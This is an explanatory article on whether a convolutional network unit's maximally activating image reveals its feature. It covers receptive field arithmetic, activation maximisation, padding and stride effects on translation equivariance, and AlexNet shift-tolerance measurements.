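# Does a Convolutional Unit's Preferred Pattern Show Its True Feature?

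## What are a unit's receptive field and preferred pattern?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly to analyse images. It passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes many numbers from those in the layer before. Training adjusts the weights in these calculations until the last layer gives useful answers, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Nobody chooses what the numbers in the middle layers stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards. One popular method is to pick one number, search for the image that makes it largest, and present that image as an explanation. If the image shows fur, the researchers say that this part of the network detects fur.

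The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from a single cell in its visual cortex, and the cell fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus, and they call the cell an edge detector. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents the computer method as the same approach applied to artificial networks. One large practical difference is that a researcher can calculate exactly how an artificial network's output changes with every pixel, and can therefore build the preferred image from scratch instead of trying out candidates.

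### Convolution, channels and units

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, which hold the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A convolutional layer processes these grids with a small block of weights called a kernel, or filter. The layer places the kernel over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath it, and adds up the products and a constant (the bias) to get one output number. It then moves the kernel along and repeats the calculation until the outputs fill a grid, called a feature map. This operation is sparse, since only a few inputs contribute to each output, and it reuses its weights, since the same kernel applies at every location (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*).

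The size of the output grid depends on the stride and the padding. The stride is the distance between one placement of the kernel and the next. The padding is a border of added values, usually zeros, that lets the kernel extend past the edge of the input. For an input *i* numbers wide, a kernel *k* wide, stride *s* and padding *p* on each side, the output is (*i* + 2*p* − *k*)/*s* + 1 numbers wide, with the fraction rounded down. With a stride of 1 and no padding, a kernel of width 3 has three placements on an input of width 5. Adding one zero on each side raises the number to five, and then increasing the stride to 2 reduces it to three.

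Each layer has many kernels, and each kernel produces its own feature map. After the weighted sum, most networks apply a non-linear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Many networks also contain pooling layers, which have no weights. Max pooling slides a window over a feature map and keeps only the largest value inside it, which shrinks the grid and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

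A channel is the set of outputs that share one kernel, one output for each position of the grid. A unit is one channel read at one position, and the number it outputs is its activation. AlexNet, which made convolutional networks popular through its success in the 2012 ImageNet image-classification challenge, has 96 kernels in its first layer, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. They move across a 227 × 227 image with a stride of 4. The formula gives (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions along each side, so every channel contains 55 × 55 = 3,025 units, all with the same 363 weights and one bias. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, count more than 1.5 million units in the whole network and describe the vast majority as "spatially offset copies of each other". In the convolutional layers they therefore tested only the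 units at the centre of the grid, which left 22,096 units to study.

Researchers use these words loosely. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, list 96 "units" for AlexNet's first layer, which is its number of channels. Nguyen and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. Treating "unit" and "feature" as synonyms causes some confusion, because it makes it hard to ask whether a picture of a unit shows its feature.

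### The receptive field

A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect its activation. For a first-layer unit, this is the patch under the kernel. A second-layer unit reads several neighbouring first-layer units with overlapping patches, so its field is larger. How much the field grows depends on the distance in image pixels between neighbouring units in the layer below, which is the product of all the strides up to that layer.

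Araujo, Norris and Sim, in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), derive the general rule. For a network with a single path from input to output, the width of the receptive field is

*r* = 1 + Σ (*k*ₗ − 1) × (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₗ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the layers *l* up to the unit's own, and *k* and *s* are the kernel width and stride of each layer. Pooling layers count in the same way as convolutional ones. For AlexNet the calculation goes as follows.

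| Layer | Kernel width | Stride | Distance between neighbouring inputs (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 67 + 2 × 16 = 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 |
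| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 |

One more pooling layer increases the receptive field to 195 pixels. Later networks have much larger receptive fields, which Araujo and colleagues calculate to be 483 pixels for the 50-layer ResNet and 1,311 for Inception v3. Both are wider than the images these networks usually process.

The formula leaves out padding because padding shifts a receptive field without changing its width, but this shift matters near the border. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet has a 13 × 13 grid of units whose fields start 16 pixels apart. With the padding of each layer included, the corner unit's field begins 64 pixels outside the image both horizontally and vertically, so only a little over a third of its area covers real pixels. Of the 169 units in a channel, 25 have fields entirely inside the image. The other 144 have the same weights, but their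 computation includes zeros added by padding.

A unit's receptive field contains all the pixels that can affect it, but most of them have little effect. This is because a pixel influences the unit along paths through the intermediate layers, and central pixels have many more paths than outer ones. For example, in a one-dimensional stack of layers with kernels of width 3 and all weights equal to 1, the five pixels in the field after two layers have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the output. After three layers, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths, so the central pixel has seven times as much influence as the outermost ones.

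Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that the influence of pixels across a unit's receptive field approaches a bell curve as layers are added. They measured a pixel's influence as the change in the unit's activation for a tiny change in the pixel. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows linearly, so the part with most of the influence, called the effective receptive field, takes up a smaller share of the full field in deeper networks. Twenty layers of 3×3 filters have a field 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence falls within the central 15. The proof covers simplified networks, with linear layers or random weights, and training can change the effective field's size. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street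 scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, and training widened the effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150.

Zhou and colleagues reached a similar result by experiment. They took the images that activated a unit most, covered 11 × 11 patches at about 5,000 places in each image, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the AlexNet-type network trained on ImageNet, units after the last pooling layer had an average measured field of 70 pixels against a theoretical 195. After the first pooling layer, the two figures were nearly equal, at 18 and 19. These measurements depend on the images chosen and the patch size, so they are estimates of a soft boundary. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) still applies the bell-curve account, using it for ResNet-50 over 5,000 photographs.

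### The search for a preferred pattern

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, and named it activation maximisation. Let *a*(*x*) be the activation of a chosen unit for an image *x*, with the network's weights frozen after training. The preferred pattern is

*x*\* = the *x* that maximises *a*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = ρ.

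The symbol ‖*x*‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this constraint on the norm, the problem often has no solution, because increasing the pattern's brightness and contrast would keep raising the activation. "Activation" here means the weighted sum plus the bias, before any non-linear function.

Erhan and colleagues searched by gradient ascent. They started from random pixel values and computed the gradient, the direction of change in the image that raises the activation fastest. They took a small step in that direction, rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising by much. Researchers still use this loop. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) run 1,000 steps per image, but adjust the image's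 frequency components instead of its pixels. They also apply random shifts and rotations, one of many regularisers that steer the search towards natural-looking images.

For a unit in the first layer no search is necessary, because algebra gives the answer. The activation is *a*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w* is the list of weights, *b* is the bias and *w* · *x* is the sum of each weight times its pixel. This sum equals ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between *w* and *x* when both are treated as arrows in a space with one axis per pixel. Training has fixed ‖*w*‖, and the constraint fixes ‖*x*‖ at ρ, so the image can only change the angle. The cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the two arrows point the same way:

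*x*\* = (ρ / ‖*w*‖) *w*, with activation ρ‖*w*‖ + *b*.

The preferred pattern is therefore a rescaled copy of the filter's weights, and it is the only solution. For any image of norm ρ, the activation depends only on the angle between that image and the preferred pattern, so the pattern is enough to rank all such images from strongest to weakest response without running the network again. AlexNet's first layer has no padding, so the result holds for all 3,025 units of a channel, each with the same pattern in a different place.

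The constraint matters even in this easy case. If we require every pixel to lie between 0 and 1 instead of fixing the norm, the best image has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. The image then shows the signs of the weights but not their relative sizes. Erhan and colleagues tried this constraint on images of handwritten digits, found the results worse, and dropped it.

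Deeper layers have no single *w*. Which units in the layers below are active, and which ones ReLU has set to zero, depends on the image, so the effective weights change as the image changes. A small example shows the consequences. Let *w* be a first-layer filter for an edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right, and let a deeper unit compute

*a*(*x*) = ReLU(*w* · *x*) + 0.9 × ReLU(−*w* · *x*).

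This unit has two peaks: the bright-to-dark edge, with activation ρ‖*w*‖, and its negative, the dark-to-bright edge, with an activation only 10% lower. Gradient ascent from a random image reaches whichever peak is on the same side as the starting image, so one picture shows only one of the edges. Erhan and colleagues suggested that a researcher who finds several peaks could average them, keep the strongest, or display them all, but averaging these two gives a blank image.

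A deep unit still has an image that activates it most among images with a fixed norm, because its activation varies continuously and the set of such images is closed and bounded. But that image is no longer guaranteed to be unique, to be found by the search, or to determine the unit's response to other images.

### One unit or the whole channel

Researchers also have to choose what to maximise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), distinguish a neuron objective, which is the activation of a channel at one position, from a channel objective, which covers all positions at once. They used the channel objective for most of the pictures in the article. *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) gives the channel objective as the sum of the channel's activations over the grid.

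The two objectives can produce different patterns. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, neighbouring units are 16 pixels apart and have fields 163 pixels wide, so a pixel in the middle of the image belongs to the fields of about 100 units in the same channel. The channel objective favours the pixel value that is best for the sum of their activations, which may not be best for any one of them. It also favours repetition, because each extra copy of a pattern that fits in the image can add to the total. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the repeated tiling in their pictures of middle and deep channels may contribute to invariance to pose and scale. But summing over positions would favour tiling anyway, so the tiles are weak evidence about the network itself. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) is more careful, because it includes both kinds of picture but bases its analyses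 only on those optimised for the centre unit of each channel.

### From picture to feature

Inferring a statement like "this unit detects faces" from such a picture takes four steps, though few papers spell them out.

1. The picture shows what drives the unit hardest.
2. Searches at other positions, and new runs of the search, would show the same thing.
3. What drives the unit hardest tells us what it responds to in general.
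4. What the unit responds to is what it represents.

For a first-layer unit without padding, the algebra above establishes every step before the claim about representation. For deeper units, each step needs its own support. The picture shows the input that activates the unit most only if the search reached the highest peak in the unit's activation and the regularisers did not push it elsewhere. If the researcher used the channel objective, the picture may not show the input that most activates any single unit.

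Researchers usually infer from the shared weights that units at different positions prefer the same pattern, as Pospisil and colleagues did when they tested only central units. But shared weights guarantee the same response only to the same input, and units near the border get different input. Erhan and colleagues checked a separate question, whether repeated searches find the same pattern, by running each search from nine random starting images.

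Erhan and colleagues were cautious about inferring a unit's general behaviour from its strongest response, writing only that a maximising pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Later authors are often bolder. In *Feature Visualization*, for example, Olah and his co-authors argue that optimisation helps to show "what a model is really looking for" because it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them in photographs. This is an advantage over collecting example images, but it concerns the causes of very high activations. Most activations of the two-peaked unit above are moderate, and a picture of one edge would mislead anyone trying to predict them.

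The final step goes from what a neuron responds to, to what it represents, and theories of representation disagree about what this requires. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) contains all four steps in a few lines. The researchers looked at the 48 test images that activated one neuron most, computed its optimal stimulus under a fixed norm, and found faces both times. They concluded that the neuron "indeed learns the concept of faces". Their specific hypothesis and two methods with different weaknesses support this conclusion better than a picture alone would. But both methods show only what activates the neuron most strongly, and neither shows how the rest of the network uses its output. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes an automated system that relies on the same inference. The system identifies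 the neurons that contributed to a classification, then generates the image that maximises the sum of their activations. That image is taken to show the features the neurons "encode" and is used to help explain the decision in words, so a mistake at any of the four steps can end up in the explanation a user reads.

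## Does a unit prefer the same pattern everywhere in the image?

Researchers who explain a whole channel with one picture assume that a search at another position would give the same picture. Few check this, because it seems to follow from the shared weights. The assumption holds for some units but not others, depending on how much of the receptive field lies inside the image.

### Where shared weights are enough

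Let *P*ⱼ(*x*) be the patch of image *x* that fills the receptive field of unit *j*. If the patch contains only real pixels, the unit's activation is

*a*ⱼ(*x*) = *f*(*P*ⱼ(*x*)),

and the function *f* is the same for every such unit, because the same kernels and pooling windows process the patch in the same arrangement. A pattern that maximises *f* in one unit's field therefore does so in all the others. This needs no experiment, provided that every other component of the network also treats all positions alike. Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range, do so only if their learned scale and offset are the same at every position, as *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) shows.

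In AlexNet, few of the deeper units meet this condition. In the fifth convolutional layer, the field of the unit at position *j* along a side of the grid, counting from 0, runs from pixel 16*j* − 64 to pixel 16*j* + 98. The image runs from pixel 0 to pixel 226, so only the 25 units at positions 4 to 8 along each side have fields made up entirely of real pixels. A common variant takes 224-pixel images and adds two pixels of padding in the first layer, which shifts the field to 16*j* − 66 through 16*j* + 96. Only positions 5 to 7 then qualify, which leaves 9 units.

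The same calculation for the other layers of the 227-pixel version shows how the share shrinks with depth.

| Layer | Units per channel | Units with only real pixels in their field | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3,025 | 3,025 | 100% |
| Convolution 2 | 729 | 529 | 73% |
| Convolution 3 | 169 | 81 | 48% |
| Convolution 4 | 169 | 49 | 29% |
| Convolution 5 | 169 | 25 | 15% |

The central units that Pospisil and colleagues tested belong to the 15%, so their results also apply to the other 24 such units in each channel, but not necessarily to the remaining 144. In the last layers of a 50-layer ResNet, the receptive fields are wider than the image, so no unit meets the condition, and shared weights do not guarantee that any two units in a channel prefer the same pattern.

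### How padding reaches the middle of the image

The strict count overstates the problem in one way. Pixels at the edge of a receptive field have little influence, so a few padded zeros there change the activation only slightly. But padding enters at every layer, sometimes very close to the unit. A corner unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer takes input from a 3 × 3 block of the fourth layer's padded output, and five of the nine positions are padding.

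Zero padding in a feature map is also an unusual input, because it makes every channel zero at that position. Even a blank part of an image usually produces some activations, because each kernel adds its bias. To show the effect of padding, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, gave a traffic-light detector an image of zeros and averaged the feature maps of each layer. Without padding, every map would be uniform. The first layer's average map was uniform because the padding matched the zeros in the image. The second had a rim one position wide, with lower values on the left and higher values on the other three sides. The rim thickened in later layers, and from about the eighth layer it formed lines that moved towards the middle.

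A layer's output can reveal a pattern's position even when the border units behave normally. For example, a kernel of width 3 can copy the pixel to its left along a row of five pixels. If only the leftmost pixel is bright, the output is 0 1 0 0 0. If only the rightmost pixel is bright, its copy would fall in a sixth position, which does not exist, so the output is 0 0 0 0 0. The largest output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, which is enough to tell left from right.

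Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that training finds solutions of this kind. Their network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 × 5 kernel, zero padding, a ReLU and global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in the map. They placed the same image patch in the top-left or bottom-right corner and trained the network to classify the patch's position, which it did with perfect accuracy.

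They then tested how far from the image edge networks could still distinguish the two positions. They shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 × 56 pixels, put each in the top-left or bottom-right of a black square 112 pixels wide, and surrounded the square with a black border 0 to 512 pixels wide. BagNet-33, whose receptive fields are only 33 pixels wide, failed once the photographs were far from the edge. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have much larger receptive fields, succeeded much farther from it. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the positions with a border of 128 pixels, which is wider than the distance from any pixel in an ordinary 224-pixel image to the nearest edge (at most 112 pixels).

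Each network did best at classifying position when Kayhan and van Gemert trained it from scratch on that task. This shows what the architecture can learn, but little about ordinary image classifiers. The networks whose convolutional weights they froze after ImageNet training are more relevant. These could classify position further from the border than networks with frozen random weights, so training on object labels alone had strengthened the position signal.

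Removing the padding does not solve the problem. A corner pixel then falls under only one placement of a 3 × 3 kernel, compared with four if there is a one-pixel border of zeros and nine for a pixel in the middle. Kayhan and van Gemert proposed a wider border, so that every kernel weight is applied to every pixel, and tested it on images of two coloured squares. They tied each class to one half of the image during training and swapped the halves for the test. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, repeated the test and found that the wider border's success depended on the black background, which has the same value as the zero padding. A network with the wider border classified 89% of the swapped images correctly on a black background but only 5% on a grey one.

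### Shifts that do not match the stride

Strides cause a separate failure, which would occur even if the image had no border. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) gives the example of max pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2, which turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. If the row shifts by one place, with the value that drops off one end returning at the other, the output is 1 1 1 1. Only shifts by an even number of places preserve the output pattern. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) derives the general rule that, for a convolution with a stride of *s*, the output moves in step with the input only for shifts that are multiples of *s*.

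The strides of successive layers multiply. Zhang measured the feature maps of a VGG network, a plain stack of 3 × 3 convolutions and pooling layers. Before the first pooling step, agreement was exact for all shifts. After it, agreement was exact only for shifts that were multiples of 2, then 4 after the next pooling step, and so on. By AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the strides multiply to 16, so one in 256 two-dimensional shifts gives exact agreement. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give a figure of one in 3,600 for the InceptionResNetV2 network.

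Neighbouring units with only real pixels in their fields still share the function *f*, so their preferred patterns are exact copies 16 pixels apart. But the channel does not necessarily respond to its pattern wherever the pattern appears. Azulay and Weiss describe a detector that fires only when an object part is exactly in the centre of its field. With a stride of 2, such a channel responds only when the part is centred on an even pixel, so along one dimension it misses half of the possible positions, even though every unit has the same preferred pattern. A channel whose units tolerate small shifts within their fields would miss fewer.

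The effect persists in current designs. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, moved handwritten digits across the input of a small network that averages each feature map over all positions before classifying. Accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling window's width, for widths of 2, 3 and 4.

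### Blind spots and lopsided weights

Alsallakh and colleagues' traffic-light detector found a small, clearly visible light in one frame of a road video but missed it in the next, after the scene had moved slightly up or down. The detector uses a layer with 512 channels to detect small objects. When the researchers averaged each channel's map over the whole test set, they saw straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes. The lines also appeared when the input was all zeros, so scene content did not cause them. Some channels also differed by region. For example, one was active mainly in the top half of the image and another mainly over the street. We cannot tell from the averages whether position or content caused this difference, because streets are nearly always at the bottom of a road scene.

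The lines raised the score for "background" in a band near the top of the image. A traffic light inside the band got a detection score of 7%, far below the threshold, but moving the scene up or down made the score high again. When the researchers placed a light at each location in turn, the failures coincided with the band. Replacing the zeros with mirrored values from the edge of the feature map made the scores nearly uniform, and the detector found lights in the former blind spot.

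The border can also affect units that never receive any padding. Several common networks shrink their feature maps five times with a stride of 2, adding one row of zeros on every side each time. With an input 224 pixels wide, the kernel reaches the zeros on the left and top but not those on the right and bottom. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average kernels near these layers were lopsided. Widths of the form 32*a* + 1 avoid the mismatch, so they retrained five networks on 225-pixel images, adding a line of constant values but no new image content. The kernels became much more symmetrical, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in all five networks (for ResNet-50, from 75.65% to 76.01%).

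A channel uses the same weights at every position, so a distortion that arises at the border during training also affects the central unit. The central unit's preferred pattern may therefore be lopsided because of the 224-pixel input format rather than anything in the photographs. The measurements are averages over many kernels, so they do not show how much any particular picture would change.

### Reading position from feature maps and channels

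If the units of a channel were identical detectors, a layer's response to a blank image would contain no information about location. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested this with two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. They froze the weights and trained a small extra layer to turn the feature maps into a target that was the same for every image, such as a ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right. They scored the output by its rank correlation with the target, where 1 is a perfect match. On photographs, ResNet-152 reached 0.93 and VGG-16 reached 0.74, while the extra layer applied directly to the image reached 0.01. ResNet-152 scored 0.99 on plain white images, so the position signal did not come from what the images showed.

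In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) traced the signal through VGG-16. The score was 0.10 when the extra layer took input from only the first block of layers and 0.66 when it took input from only the fifth. Removing the padding from the trained network lowered the overall score from 0.74 to 0.38.

These scores are less reliable than they look. Lin and colleagues repeated the read-out with five training runs for each kind of padding and found that the scores varied more between runs than between kinds of padding. For VGG-19, the method gave a lower score after training than before. They measured the effect of padding more directly by cropping images out of 480 large satellite photographs. They ran each crop through the network twice, once with ordinary padding and once with the real surroundings in place of the padding, and took the average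 difference between the two sets of features as the contribution of the padding. Relative to the normal variation of the features, this contribution was about 18 times larger in VGG-19 after training on ImageNet than before, and about 9 times larger in ResNet-50. Most of the increase came in the first ten passes through the training data, and padding with random values did not prevent it.

The position signal is real and training strengthens it, but these measurements concern whole layers, while a preferred pattern belongs to a unit of one channel. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) studied individual channels in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They put a small photograph in one cell of a grid on a black image. They gave the network's last layer one channel per cell, averaged each channel over all positions, and trained the network to name the cell. The network named the correct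 cell every time, on grids of up to 7 × 7. A convolutional channel can therefore learn to respond to almost any object, provided that the object is in one particular place.

Islam and colleagues looked for such channels in a network with an ordinary task, labeling the pixels of street scenes. They ranked its 2,048 channels by how much each channel's average activation differed between an image and its mirror image. Switching off the top 500 lowered the network's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 74.0% to 64.7%, while switching off 500 random channels lowered it only to 70.5%. Mirroring changes the shape of objects as well as their place, so a channel that prefers cars facing left would also rank high. Rankings that used mirrored kernels to control for this gave a similar result.

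They also picked out channels that were more active for pedestrians on the left than for the same pedestrians mirrored to the right. Switching off the ten strongest of these lowered performance on the left half of the image by 0.6 percentage points, while switching off the ten strongest channels for the right lowered it by 0.08 points. The gap widened as they switched off more channels.

### A damaged detector or a feature with a location?

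Suppose a channel responds strongly to traffic lights in most of the image and weakly near the bottom. Its feature could be "traffic light", with the image border interfering with detection, or "traffic light in the upper part of the image", with the border providing information about location. The responses are the same in both cases. If the border interferes, the central unit's preferred pattern shows the feature correctly, and the units near the edge are faulty copies. If location is part of the feature, the preferred pattern omits the location, because the search for that pattern fixes the unit's position in advance.

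The readings imply different results if someone removes the border's influence on that one channel and changes nothing else. To test this, an experimenter could move the pattern across the image in steps that match the accumulated stride, which avoids misalignment, and record the response at each position. They could then repeat this with real surroundings instead of padding, as Lin and colleagues did. Finally, they could insert the corrected feature map into the ordinary network and see how its predictions change. If the border was damaging a general detector, the predictions should stay as good or improve. If the channel's feature includes a location, they should get worse, because the network should start to predict traffic lights on the road surface.

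The experiments so far cover parts of this test. The detector of Alsallakh and colleagues supports the damage reading, since new padding restored the missing detections, although they changed the padding for all channels at once. The street-scene results support the location reading only moderately. Switching a channel off removes both its response to the pattern and its dependence on place, so a channel with a general feature that happens to be useful on the left would produce the same drop. The padding signal also grows during training, which fits the location reading better because a mere side effect of the border would not be expected to grow. Lin and colleagues conclude that networks build the signal because it helps them learn, but they did not test this by removing it from a trained network.

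The right reading of a given channel probably depends on the task. Islam and colleagues found that position information can help a network label the pixels of a scene but can hurt it at recognising textures, where position is irrelevant. The drone planner in *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) needs to know where in the image an obstacle is. When its designers removed the step that supplied this explicitly, performance hardly changed, which they attribute to position information leaking in through zero padding. The training data matter too. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) reports a much stronger dependence on position in a vision transformer trained on images with captions than in one trained on images alone.

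Vision transformers split an image into patches and usually receive each patch's position as an explicit input, so they need no border to learn it. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of position dependence in DINOv2 and DINOv3, two transformers trained without labels. Some of their channels have values that form a smooth ramp across the image almost regardless of what the image shows. A simple linear formula using all of DINOv3's channels recovered 97% of the variation in patch position on microscope images. For four of the five transformers trained with labels or captions, the figure was between 7% and 21%. Setting DINOv2's four most positional channels to zero reduced its figure only from 86% to 84%, so the remaining channels also carry the information. A search for the preferred pattern of a ramp channel would still produce a picture,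 but it would reflect only the small part of the channel's activation that depends on the image.

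## Does the pattern's place inside the receptive field matter?

Even when all the units of a channel prefer the same pattern, each may respond to it only at one particular place in its receptive field. From AlexNet's second convolutional layer on, the fields are wide enough for a shape a few dozen pixels across to move within them. If a unit's preferences change as the shape moves, the shape alone does not fully describe what the unit detects.

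### How a unit becomes tolerant to shifts

Convolution alone does not make a single unit tolerant of changes in a pattern's position. When a pattern moves across the image, the strong response moves to another unit of the channel, a property called equivariance. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) traces the common belief that convolutional networks are translation-invariant by design to a confusion between equivariance and invariance. Suppose a first-layer filter has the weights −1, 2, −1, and the input is a row of zeros with a single 1. The unit centred on the 1 has an activation of 2. If the 1 moves one pixel to the right, that unit's activation drops to −1, and its right-hand neighbour's activation becomes 2.

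Max pooling adds some tolerance to shifts. A pooling unit that takes the largest of three neighbouring activations, centred on the original position of the 1, still outputs 2 after a shift of one pixel in either direction, but outputs 0 after a shift of two. In AlexNet's first pooling layer, the three inputs along each side are 4 pixels apart, so the window spans 8 pixels.

Deeper units can tolerate larger shifts if their weights allow it. A unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer reads a 3 × 3 block of positions, 16 pixels apart, from each of its input channels. Suppose one of those channels responds to corners. If the unit has a large positive weight for that channel at all nine positions, a corner can move by 16 or even 32 pixels and still activate it. If only the middle weight is large, the corner has to be in the middle. Training determines which arrangement a unit has. In a preliminary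 analysis, Pospisil and colleagues found that units with more uniform weights across positions tend to be more tolerant of shifts, although the relationship is weaker in higher layers.

Measurements on whole networks also suggest that training matters for tolerating shifts. In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) found that the most important factor was data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images, such as shifted ones. The number of pooling layers and the size of the filters had only a secondary effect. In the work of Alabau-Bosque and colleagues, networks that pool by averaging each feature map over all positions coped better with shifted images, but not with rotated or rescaled ones.

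### Testing AlexNet with 362 shapes

Pospisil and colleagues measured how well single units in AlexNet tolerate shifts in a pattern's position. Their method applies to any convolutional network, but their results are now historical, since later networks can behave differently. For example, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) found in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* that some early units of VGG-19 respond to a texture however it is shifted, and that such units are much rarer in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50.

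The test images were 51 simple closed shapes, most of them shown at eight rotations, for a total of 362 images. Neuroscientists had designed them to study V4, an area midway along the monkey's visual pathway where many neurons respond to curved outlines. Pospisil and colleagues drew the shapes in white on black, with the largest 32 pixels across, and moved each one horizontally across the image in steps of 2 pixels.

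At each position, a unit gives a list of 362 responses. The position-correlation function is the correlation between the lists at a reference position, such as the centre of the field, and at another position, plotted against the distance between them. A correlation of 1 means that the unit has the same relative preferences in both places, and a correlation of 0 means that its preferences in one place do not help predict those in the other. Pospisil and colleagues plotted this function next to the unit's overall response at each position, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared responses.

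One example is Conv2-113, the central unit of channel 113 in the second convolutional layer. When shapes were at the centre of its receptive field, the unit seemed to detect sharp corners pointing to the upper left. A simple model with that preference predicted its responses with a correlation of almost 0.8, and the eight shapes that produced its strongest responses all had such a corner. When the shapes were moved about 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but its responses to the different shapes had a near-zero correlation with those at the centre. At that distance, the largest shapes extend three or four pixels beyond the 51-pixel field, which may have reduced the correlation a little but is unlikely to explain its complete loss.

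A unit can respond strongly in two places and prefer a different shape in each. Suppose, for example, that it gives these responses to four shapes.

| Shape | Response at the centre | Response to the left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

The overall response is √(81 + 49 + 9 + 1) = 11.8 at the centre and √(36 + 0 + 64 + 4) = 10.2 on the left, which is 86% as strong. To get the correlation, we subtract each column's mean, which is 5 at the centre and 4 on the left. The differences are 4, 2, −2, −4 at the centre and 2, −4, 4, −2 on the left. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the products gives 8 − 8 − 8 + 8 = 0, so the correlation is zero. The unit prefers A at the centre and C on the left, but this change can't be seen from its overall response.

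To summarise a unit in one number, Pospisil and colleagues defined a translation-invariance score:

TI = Σ Cov(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) / Σ SD(*p*ᵢ) SD(*p*ⱼ).

Here *p*ᵢ is the list of responses at position *i*, Cov is the covariance, SD is the standard deviation, and both sums run over all pairs of different positions. With only two positions, the score is the ordinary correlation. With more positions, a pair counts for less when its responses vary little, so a few weak responses near the edge of the field cannot dominate the score.

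Conv2-113 scores 0.70, which sounds fairly tolerant for a unit whose preferences change completely within 13 pixels. The score is this high partly because it covers only positions where every shape fits inside the field, and partly because it averages over many pairs of positions, including close neighbours. If we add a third position to the example above, halfway between the other two and with responses that are the average of theirs, its correlation with each is 0.71. The score for all three positions is 0.41, even though the outer two are uncorrelated.

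The score also does not measure changes in response strength. Strictly, translation invariance means that the response itself stays the same when the pattern moves, but a unit whose responses to every shape fall by 90% away from the centre still has a score of 1, because its relative preferences have not changed. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) found that many units in AlexNet's second-last layer responded less as a shape moved away from a preferred place, usually near the centre. For a substantial fraction, this place was much the same for different shapes.

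### Deeper layers, monkey neurons and untrained networks

Conv2-113 was typical of its layer, where the average correlation fell quickly even for small shifts. In the fourth convolutional layer, the average correlation fell about as gradually as the overall response. In the last layers, which are fully connected (each unit takes input from the whole previous layer), the correlation hardly fell even for shifts larger than the shapes.

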